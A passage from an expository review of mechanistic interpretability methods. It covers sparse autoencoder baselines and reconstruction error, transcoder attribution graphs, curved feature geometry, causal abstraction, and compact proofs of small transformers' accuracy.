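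| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the probing test, researchers pick the latents that best separate two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and train a simple classifier on them. A classifier that guesses at random would score 0.5. SAEs with random parts do well on this test partly because, among more than 70,000 latents, a few will track almost any concept by chance. Even with a fixed random encoder, about 30% of latents had explanations that scored above 0.7.

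However, the ordinary SAEs were usually better. Across three layers in two models, they had a statistically significant advantage in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. The random baselines came close to the trained SAEs on only some tests.

The editing scores are also easy to misread, because each is the average of two results, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would fail completely at the first and succeed completely at the second, so it would score about 0.5. In Llama 3 8B, one SAE with fixed random directions had collapsed so badly that it explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the ordinary SAE. At that layer the test hardly distinguishes a working SAE from a useless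 one. On the Gemma layer in the table, fixed random directions scored only 0.05 above doing nothing, while the ordinary SAE scored 0.22 above it. The SAE with directions near a random start edited as well as the ordinary SAE, and the scoring method does not easily account for that result.

TopK's success on artificial data didn't carry over to this part of the study, where TopK SAEs with random parts were again competitive with ordinary ones. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that SAEs learn to choose well among directions that barely change. In one training run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the steps and 0.86 by the end, but at the 5% mark most directions were still close to where they had started. If many directions stay there, different seeds should give different dictionaries.

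These results don't show that the network has no definite features or that every latent of a trained SAE is arbitrary. Comparing seeds would show that at least one of the baselines is arbitrary, because two sets of directions drawn uniformly at random in thousands of dimensions would have almost no close matches.

### Different descriptions of the same thing

One reply to all these results is that a network can have many correct descriptions, just as rotating a map's grid changes the coordinates of every town but not the distances between them. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Usha Bhalla and colleagues, who argue that if a concept takes up several dimensions, several sets of SAE directions can describe it equally well, so we should expect SAEs trained with different seeds to learn different sets. This is clearly right for the circles in the modular-addition networks.

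In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and to look for whatever stays the same across seeds and other conditions. This may be a subspace instead of a single latent.

Two dictionaries are like two grids only if they contain the same information and there is a rule for converting one into the other. SAEs of different sizes often fail this requirement. For example, if a dictionary contains no information about "make sure", no conversion can recover it from that dictionary.

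The dictionaries would also have to agree about interventions, including those that take the activation outside the data. The six-latent and nine-latent lists of coloured shapes are interchangeable only for ordinary objects. Suppose each colour and each shape has its own direction, at right angles to the others. Both lists then describe a blue square perfectly. If a researcher removes the blue, the six-latent list describes what is left as a square with no colour, but the nine-latent list can't describe it at all, because each of its latents contains as much colour as shape.

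Switching off a latent is an even less reliable way to compare two dictionaries. If one dictionary has separate latents for "blue" and "square", switching off "blue" leaves the square, whereas switching off the other dictionary's single "blue square" latent removes both. To compare the dictionaries fairly, researchers would have to make the same change to the activation and check what each dictionary predicts for the later layers.

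Finding a shared subspace is a good start, but on its own it reveals little about the computation, especially if the subspace takes up 60% of the available dimensions. In modular addition, researchers could also describe what the network does with each plane, and their description still holds if the axes are rotated.

The choice of dictionary matters most for claims that something is absent from a model. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of a model's features would let researchers verify that it will never lie. But if one SAE has no latent for lying, another might have one, since 70% of the features in the Llama experiment were not shared. Researchers would have to show that nothing in the activations plays that role, whichever directions they use to describe the activations.

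## What a list of directions leaves out

Even a dictionary that came out the same in every training run would be incomplete. Its latents don't add up exactly to the activation, and some of the network's representations have a shape, such as a circle, that no single latent reveals.

### How much the error matters

Explained variance counts a missing part of an activation the same whether or not later layers use it. To find out how much the missing part matters, researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers and measure how much worse the predictions become.

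Researchers often report the quality of a reconstruction as the share of the loss recovered. Suppose a model's prediction loss is normally 3.0, rises to 3.3 when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, and rises to 10 when the activation is set to zero. The reconstruction then recovers (10 − 3.3)/(10 − 3.0), or 96%. This percentage makes the reconstruction seem better than it is, because setting a whole layer to zero ruins almost any model's predictions. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise in loss of 0.23 was enough to make the predictions as poor as they had been 12% of the way through training.

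The loss can also stay the same while the predictions change. If the original model and the altered one both give the correct token a probability of 40% but give the other tokens different probabilities, their losses are the same. KL divergence compares the probabilities of all the tokens, so it detects the difference.

In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation in GPT-2 Small with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions, as measured by KL divergence, roughly two to four and a half times as much as replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. This suggested that SAEs were systematically missing things that mattered to the network.

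But random directions are a lenient standard, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random change is mostly along directions in which they hardly vary. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* used more realistic changes, each the difference between two artificial activations with the same mean and pattern of variation as real ones. SAE errors generally had about the same effect as these changes, though the comparison varied by layer. An SAE's error therefore seems to do about as much damage as a realistic change of the same size, and that damage is still considerable.

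The same experiments show that squared error can be a poor measure of this damage. End-to-end SAEs, which learn partly from the network's final predictions, generally have a large squared error but change the predictions little. They may do this by sending the computation along a different path through the later layers, so one variant also penalises errors in those layers.

### What the error contains

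In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), using about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the activation predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared size of the error. Another predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE.

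A missing feature would produce this kind of predictability. If a feature lies along a direction d and no latent represents it, the error contains the feature's strength times d. As long as interference is low, a weighted sum of the activation's entries gives that strength, so this part of the error is a linear function of the activation. A larger dictionary could remove this part by adding a latent for the feature. The error predicted by the linear formula pointed in a substantially different direction from the activation, so the formula wasn't merely correcting for reconstructions that were too short.

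Engels and his coauthors called the remainder nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, while the linear part of the error shrank. In some other layers, nonlinear error also fell somewhat. Leo Gao and colleagues had already found that the total error levels off above zero as SAEs get larger. They suggested that activations might contain structure too dense for SAE latents to represent, such as random noise.

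Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error to see whether the two parts differed in kind. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. Latents from the nonlinear error were also about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the direction one would expect if nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features, but they are small.

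Nonlinear error still affects the model's predictions. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved those predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

Nonlinear error can come from an SAE's encoder rather than an unfamiliar kind of computation. The clock-face SAE had the right dictionary but still made errors, because its encoder couldn't calculate the correct strengths for every combination. The published version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* postulates an "introduced error", which would come from the SAE itself instead of from features it lacks.

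If a weak encoder were the main cause of the error, a better one should reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a search algorithm that chose the latents for each activation step by step. Total unexplained variance fell by only 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part hardly changed. They had somewhat more success using SAEs on the components that feed into the layer, which predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error.

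A dictionary that reconstructs activations well can still leave out information about how latents combine. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an attempt to build artificial activations from latents. Matching some of the statistical and geometric properties of real combinations made the artificial activations more realistic. But small perturbations have little effect on real activations, and the artificial ones lacked this stability. The dictionary alone evidently doesn't specify which combinations are normal for the network.

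Newer designs reduce some errors. Reconstructions from JumpReLU and TopK SAEs are less likely to be too short, though in Engels and colleagues' experiments they were still about 10% shorter than the activations. Skip transcoders add a direct linear path from input to output, so the latents no longer have to capture the part of the output that a linear formula could predict. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that skip transcoders had a better trade-off between interpretability and damage to the model's predictions than SAEs did. But the linear path isn't a list of features, so researchers have to explain separately what it does.

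### Errors across many layers

Errors can build up when researchers replace every layer with a reconstruction. If each reconstruction keeps 99% of the variance at its layer, and the errors neither cancel nor grow, about 77% is left after 26 layers (0.99²⁶ ≈ 0.77). At 95% per layer, 26% is left. At 85%, about what the ordinary SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' study kept, less than 2% is left. In a real network, errors might partly cancel, or later layers might amplify them.

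Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic faced this problem in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) when they tried to follow a language model's computation from prompt to output. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for all the model's MLPs. Each of its latents reads from one layer's residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents and an average error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million latents and an error of 21.7%. The calculation for 26 layers doesn't apply directly to these figures, because each MLP adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it.

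Swapping the MLPs for the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's 50% of the time. The test included only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This left out the easiest tokens, on which the two models would presumably agree more often.

Half is not enough for a reliable account of a particular prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues also built a local replacement model for each prompt they studied. They ran the original model on the prompt, recorded what the transcoder missed at every layer and token, and added the missing amounts back as constants. They also froze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The local replacement then reproduces the original's output exactly. In the attribution graph, a diagram of the computation, each constant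 appears as an error node with arrows leading out but none leading in.

The local replacement's error nodes add constants that make its output match the original model's exactly on a given input, so the match is no evidence that the mechanism is right. Suppose part of an MLP computes x², and the transcoder has learned to approximate it by 2x + 2. When x is 3, the MLP returns 9 and the transcoder 8, so the error node adds 1. If researchers then raise x to 5, the error node still adds 1, and the local replacement returns 13 while the MLP returns 25. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement to an approximation of a curve that is accurate near one point and less accurate further away. When they changed latents in the local replacement and the original model, the two responded fairly similarly one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over subsequent layers.

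Error nodes hide more of the computation on some prompts than on others. In one example that the researchers consider representative, they could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they could trace 37%. In an extreme case, the prompt was a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. A transcoder is likely to do worst on unusual inputs like this one, because it was trained on few similar examples.

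Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the tokens after "(B)". It didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because the model used attention to do that.

### When the replacement takes a shortcut

A transcoder can also reproduce a network's outputs through different intermediate steps. When researchers used a separate transcoder for each layer, the 18-layer model seemed to complete an analogy about capitals and countries through a chain of seven Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into latents at the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But the single-layer transcoders had also shown latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other across layers. If this also happens in the original model, the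 simpler graph omits it.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training encourages these transcoders to skip intermediate steps in a network's computation. Its main example is a hand-built network with four on/off inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder learned to reproduce the network's outputs for all 16 input combinations, but it computed the final answer directly from the inputs, without using the first layer's results. It therefore wrongly predicts that changing those results wouldn't affect the network's answer.

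The sparsity penalty creates this incentive because it depends on the combined length of everything a latent writes. If one latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower than for two separate latents that each write a vector of length 1. (The actual penalty also flattens off for large values.) The penalty therefore favours a single early latent over a faithful sequence of steps.

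Ordinary transcoders can take shortcuts too. An essay in the Transcoder section of the Transformer Circuits Thread uses a network that computes absolute values, which takes just two ReLU neurons for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the network receives a list of ten numbers, and one particular list recurs often in the data. The network still handles each number separately. A transcoder can use fewer active latents by giving that whole list its own latent, which outputs all ten answers at once. Chan described the same choice between memorising individual images and finding the variables, and reconstruction error would not reveal which of these the transcoder had done.

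### Circular features

Latents can also obscure structure that they reconstruct well. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, whose definition of an irreducible feature includes circles, found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. On a circle, Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, whereas on a line running from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be farthest apart. Counting forward three days is a rotation, as in the modular-addition networks.

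Suppose an SAE has n latents evenly spaced around a circle of radius one, and only one can be active at a time. For a point at an angle θ from the nearest latent's direction, the best strength is cos θ. The error is then at right angles to that direction and has length sin θ. The worst case is a point halfway between two latents, where θ = π/n, so

worst squared error = sin²(π/n)

| Latents on the circle | Worst squared error | Average squared error |
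|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 18% |
| 8 | 15% | 5% |
| 16 | 4% | 1.3% |
| 32 | 1% | 0.3% |

Two perpendicular axes describe every point on the unit circle exactly, since the point at angle θ is (cos θ, sin θ). An SAE's latents can't have negative strengths, so it would need four of them, one for each of the positive and negative directions of the two axes, with up to two active at once.

Even when two latents can be active, adding latents to the list always lowers the worst-case sparsity penalty. Two neighbouring latents can exactly rebuild the point halfway between them, with strengths that add up to 1/cos(π/n). The sum is 1.41 for four latents, 1.08 for eight and 1.005 for 32. Because the penalty keeps falling, the circle doesn't determine how many latents there should be.

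The days of the week occupy only seven points, so seven latents could reproduce them with no error. But a list of latents labelled "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on wouldn't show that the days form a circle, because that information is in the angles between the directions. Anyone who ignored the angles could also mispredict the effects of steering. For example, adding an equal amount of the Thursday direction to a Monday activation gives a vector that points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday and has less than half the normal length.

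### Counting characters on a curve

Some features lie on curves more complicated than circles. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters are already on the line, work out how many more will fit, and compare that number with the length of the next word.

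The model's average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 traced a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear formula could still predict the count from an activation almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, so a good linear fit does not show that the model stores the count along a single direction. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold, because one number is enough to specify a position along it, even though it bends through several dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this is an efficient compromise, since a straight line would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart and a separate dimension for every count would take up too much space.

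Ten latents tracked the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the count increased. With two or three active at a time, the latents reproduced the curve closely, apart from slight kinks near each latent's direction. Dictionaries of different sizes contained similar latents, though some latents split by line width. The choice of latents was therefore less arbitrary than it would be on a perfectly symmetrical circle.

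Two experiments give good evidence that the model uses the curve. In the first, removing the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In the second, the researchers took a 42-character line and replaced its position on the curve with the average position for other character counts. Changing only those six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

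The curve also makes some of the computation easier to describe. The line's total width lies on a similar curve, and some attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a particular offset, so that the two match closely when the line is nearly full. If ten latents described each quantity, the same comparison could involve up to a hundred connections between pairs of latents. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". Later, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a single flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

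Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. They found the curve through the latents. They had first tried to study the task without the latents and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The geometric description took a lot of work and required a quantity as easy to measure as a character count.

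### Shapes spread over many latents

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how SAEs usually represent curved shapes and distinguishes three outcomes. In capture, the same small group of latents describes the whole shape, as two axes describe a circle. In shattering, different latents cover different regions, with almost no overlap. In dilution, the regions overlap and the shape is spread across so many latents that no small group accounts for it. Most of these researchers work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools.

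They first tried this on artificial activations made by adding together a few of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents were active at a time. The shapes shattered when fewer were active and became diluted when many more were.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* examines the shapes traced by quantities such as temperature, age, colour and year in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It uses five kinds of SAE trained on that layer and keeps only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a shape long after the latents outnumbered the shape's dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. Some of the latents for year tracked the last digit, so they were active once a decade, and others tracked the decade. For temperature, one latent represented cold weather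 and another represented extreme heat, at the other end of the curve. Both labels are reasonable, but they don't show that the two latents belong to one scale.

The researchers found these curves by feeding the model sentences that differed mainly in one quantity. But activations can trace a curve that no later layer uses, as the Apollo essay pointed out. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually. This shows that the path affects the output, but a network might respond gradually to a move between two activations whatever shape they lay on. The line-break experiments are stronger evidence that the model uses the curve, since they link it to specific operations.

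Researchers can sometimes reassemble a shape from its latents. Bhalla and colleagues used a statistical model from physics to estimate which latents tend to be active together and which exclude each other. This method correctly grouped the latents for colours, days and temperature, whereas comparing their directions did not. It also found an unexpected group related to measurement error and uncertainty in science. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround because it becomes unreliable when latents respond to several things at once.

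### Noise, missing features or something else

Engels and colleagues found that restoring what SAEs leave out improved the network's predictions, which wouldn't happen if the network ignored it. The leftover therefore isn't pure noise, although pure noise would explain an error that stays the same however large the dictionary becomes. Some of it may still be noise, since their measurements were averages.

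There is better evidence that part of what a list of directions leaves out is more features of the same kind. Larger dictionaries contain latents that smaller ones lack, such as the one for "make sure", and the linear error shrinks as dictionaries grow. But if the trends Engels and colleagues observed continue, even very large SAEs will have some linear error.

The constant nonlinear error is the best candidate for something that a list of directions leaves out, but circles alone can't easily explain it. Doubling the number of latents on a circle cuts the worst error to about a quarter, so that error should soon disappear as the dictionary grows. Shapes that fill more dimensions need many more latents. With one active latent, the same improvement takes about 2⁵, or 32, times as many latents on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions, and about half a million times as many in twenty dimensions.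 The error from such a shape would look constant over any range of dictionary sizes researchers could try. Errors introduced by the SAE itself could look the same, and the experiments so far don't distinguish between the two.

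## Measuring how closely an explanation matches the network

Reconstruction error and KL divergence measure how well a dictionary reproduces activations and predictions, but they don't test whether an explanation describes the network's intermediate steps correctly. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce all 16 outputs of a hand-built network and still get those steps wrong. Causal abstraction tests the steps more directly. Researchers make corresponding changes to the network and the explanation, then check whether the results still match.

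### Matching interventions

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the theory for neural networks. They compare the network with a simpler model, usually an algorithm with a few variables. One map, τ, translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. Another, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

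τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening on the algorithm.

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, a, b and c. We suspect that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c, and that a certain group of neurons holds S. To test this, we run the network on 4, 5 and 7 and record the activations of those neurons. We then run it on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite the same neurons with the recorded values. If our explanation is right, this changes S from 3 to 9 while c stays 3, so the network should output 12. If it does, the explanation passes the test. Researchers call this method an interchange intervention.

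Now suppose the network adds b and c first, and the neurons hold b + c. The value we write into them is then 12, the network adds a = 1, and the answer is 13. Both networks add correctly on every ordinary input, so only the intervention distinguishes them. One test isn't enough, though, because both networks would have given 12 if we had recorded the neurons on 4, 5 and 6 instead.

An explanation can leave out most of a network and still be exact about the part it describes. Geiger and colleagues show that exact abstraction always consists of ignoring some variables, merging several into one, or treating different values of a variable as the same. The addition algorithm, for example, doesn't specify how the neurons encode S or what the other neurons do. A lossless dictionary, by contrast, has to reproduce every activation.

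The result also covers only the interventions that researchers consider. An interchange intervention uses only values that some real input produces, so it could never raise the blue egg's colour to 2, the change that exposed the class dictionary in the eggs-and-cubes example.

### Degrees of match

Explanations of trained networks rarely pass every test, so researchers need a way to score partial success. They usually use interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues treat it as a special case of a more general method, in which one chooses a measure of the difference between two states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average.

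*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) had earlier proposed a worst-case measure, the largest difference between the two sides of the equation under any allowed intervention, in any circumstances.

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the measures produce different results. An algorithm can add only multiples of ten, so it approximates ordinary addition by rounding. If it rounds down, it adds 17 and 25 as 10 + 20 = 30, but the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. Its answer is 10 too low when the last digits add up to ten or more, as they do for 45 of the 100 possible pairs, and correct otherwise. Its average error is therefore 4.5, its worst error is 10, and it is correct 55% of the time.

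Beckers and colleagues define averaged versions of their measure as well as a worst-case version, because the purpose of an abstraction is often to set aside rare cases. The ideal gas law, for instance, may be meant only for gases in equilibrium. Similarly, someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest, even if the average temperature would be right.

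Whether researchers can ignore rare cases depends on what they want the explanation for. Suppose they have an explanation of how a chatbot decides to refuse requests. They test it on 100 pairs of prompts, and it fails on two, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 98%. But if they wanted to understand how the chatbot handles disguised harmful requests, and only those two pairs contain one, the explanation's accuracy is 0% on the cases they need it for.

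If a wrong output counts as an error of 1, the worst-case measure is 1, which at least shows that something is wrong. However, it would also be 1 if the explanation had failed only on a string of random characters. It would be better to choose test pairs that reflect the explanation's purpose. If disguised requests made up half of the test and the explanation kept failing on them, its score would fall to about 50%. With only two such pairs, an explanation that was right about 30% of disguised requests would still fail on both about half the time, so the researchers would need many more.

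### Perfect scores that mean nothing

An explanation can match a network perfectly and still be useless if it contains too little information. For example, a model might have a single variable with only one possible value. We can map every state of the network to that value and every intervention to no change. The equation then always holds, so the model meets the definition of an exact abstraction of any network, even though it predicts nothing about the network.

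Requiring the algorithm to give the same outputs as the network rules this model out, but it doesn't rule out a lookup table that goes straight from inputs to outputs. The table has no intermediate variables to intervene on, so it matches the network whenever it lists the network's outputs correctly, even though it doesn't explain how the network computes them.

A subtler problem arises when the explanation does have intermediate variables but the map between them and the network's activations is too flexible. Variables often aren't stored in separate neurons, so researchers usually look for a reversible map that rewrites a layer's activation in new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to each variable, swap a variable's coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back into an activation and run the remaining layers. They train the map on many such swaps to make the network's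 outputs match the algorithm's.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it. They make some further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as pieces of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
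- At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.

They argue that these assumptions are mostly realistic. For example, they show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps every input distinct, if we ignore numerical rounding.

The addition network shows roughly why the result holds. Suppose again that the network adds b and c first, while the algorithm computes S = a + b. Every input has its own activation, so a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the activation and compute S. After the swap, the coordinates are S = 9 and c = 3. The map only has to convert them into an activation from which the network outputs 12, and the assumptions guarantee that one exists. The network then appears to use S, even though only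 the map computes it.

Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. Their proof shows that a suitable map exists but not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples, so they tested that separately.

### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

In one task, a small network receives two pairs of objects and has to output "true" if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Sutter and colleagues looked for this algorithm's variables in the network using individual neurons, linear maps (which amount to rotating the axes) and nonlinear maps built from a reversible neural network. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With nonlinear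 maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex nonlinear map also scored more than 80% on a network with random weights.

Not every algorithm matched in practice. One that copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues found signs that the information was present in the network and that their nonlinear map was too small to extract it.

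They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time or in reverse. The Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million didn't.

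The nonlinear map could align the algorithm with models of every size, including those that couldn't do the task. The match was perfect at every size when the weights were random. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A high score from such a map evidently can't show that the network has learned the algorithm.

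But the maps did much worse when Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing. The maps had worked on new test sentences in the main experiments, so an ordinary held-out test set was not strict enough to catch the problem. Holding out an entire class of inputs, such as a set of names, better tests whether a map has found something general. Repeating the analysis on a random network is also a useful check, because a score that a random network can match is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

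### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to require the map to be linear. The theorem then no longer applies, and an explanation can fail to match the network. Linear maps still allow variables that take up several dimensions, including curved ones such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count, because a flat subspace can contain a curve.

Researchers then have to justify the restriction, and they usually do so with the linear representation hypothesis. But how a network represents its variables is part of what they are trying to find out. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. A linear map could miss such a variable, so a low score might mean that the algorithm is wrong or only that the map is too simple.

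A better argument for linear maps is that the next layer can read a direction in one step but can't first run an eight-layer neural network. If only such a network can extract a variable, the next layer can't use that variable directly. The argument isn't decisive, because the network being explained has many layers and could extract a nonlinear variable gradually.

In the language models, the scores from linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't formally justify the intuition. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so the maps may also have learned part of the task. Researchers who use trained classifiers to look for information in activations have argued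 for years, without agreement, about how complex those classifiers should be. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case how complex a map to allow, and weighing its accuracy against its complexity when there is no independent reason to expect linear representations.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a strict restriction may leave many possible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. They considered only whole neurons and groups of neurons, without rotating the activations.

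They first searched for circuits that still compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0 as "true", and AND if we count only 2 as "true". The other neurons in the circuit rule out some labels, but many combinations of labels remain.

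Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold their variables. They found 159 mappings from variables to neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including mappings for both algorithms. So a perfect score on this standard test did not show which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

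When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that a single extra node is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

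Some of this ambiguity may come from the set-up. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases that could distinguish rival explanations. The neuron that computes a sum is ambiguous only because each neuron had to be read as either true or false, whereas "the number of true inputs" would describe it exactly. The circuit test also checks only whether part of the network could do the task on its own, not whether the whole network relies on that part. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but there was no significant further drop after four gates.

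They did find the same problem in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They acknowledge that large language models might be different but say that anyone who believes they are should explain why.

Whether it matters that several explanations survive depends on the purpose. If every surviving explanation correctly predicts the effects of the interventions someone plans to perform, they can use any of them. Physicists similarly choose between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions but describe different underlying quantities. But someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses needs a stricter test. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to give a causal justification for whatever it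 leaves out.

### Explanations that prove something

Researchers can also judge an explanation by what it helps them prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use explanations to derive guaranteed lower limits on a network's accuracy. Running the network on every input would give its exact accuracy, but this takes a very long time for all but the smallest tasks, so an explanation should provide a shortcut. Wherever the explanation is incomplete, researchers must assume that the unexplained part harms accuracy as much as it could, so every approximation weakens the guarantee.

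Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The explanation is that the head pays more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to.

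The table shows the average results for four kinds of proof. The researchers estimated each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Run only simplified inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | about 2 million | 34.9% |

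The simplified inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Attention takes a weighted average of what each number contributes, so the researchers could prove that a network must be right about an input if it is right about all the simplified versions of it. Checking only the simplified inputs takes about four million times fewer operations than running the network on every input, and it lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

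Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Because the head attends only weakly to numbers well below the largest, a proof can treat all of them as one case and assume the worst about what the head would copy from them. This saves time, but that worst case may not occur for most inputs, so the guarantee drops to 70.2%.

The last two rows differ mainly in how they combine the worst cases. Suppose one part of a network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. But if we take the worst case for each part separately, we get 0 and −10, for a total of −10, which assumes that y is both 0 and 10. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this error by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before they look for the worst case.

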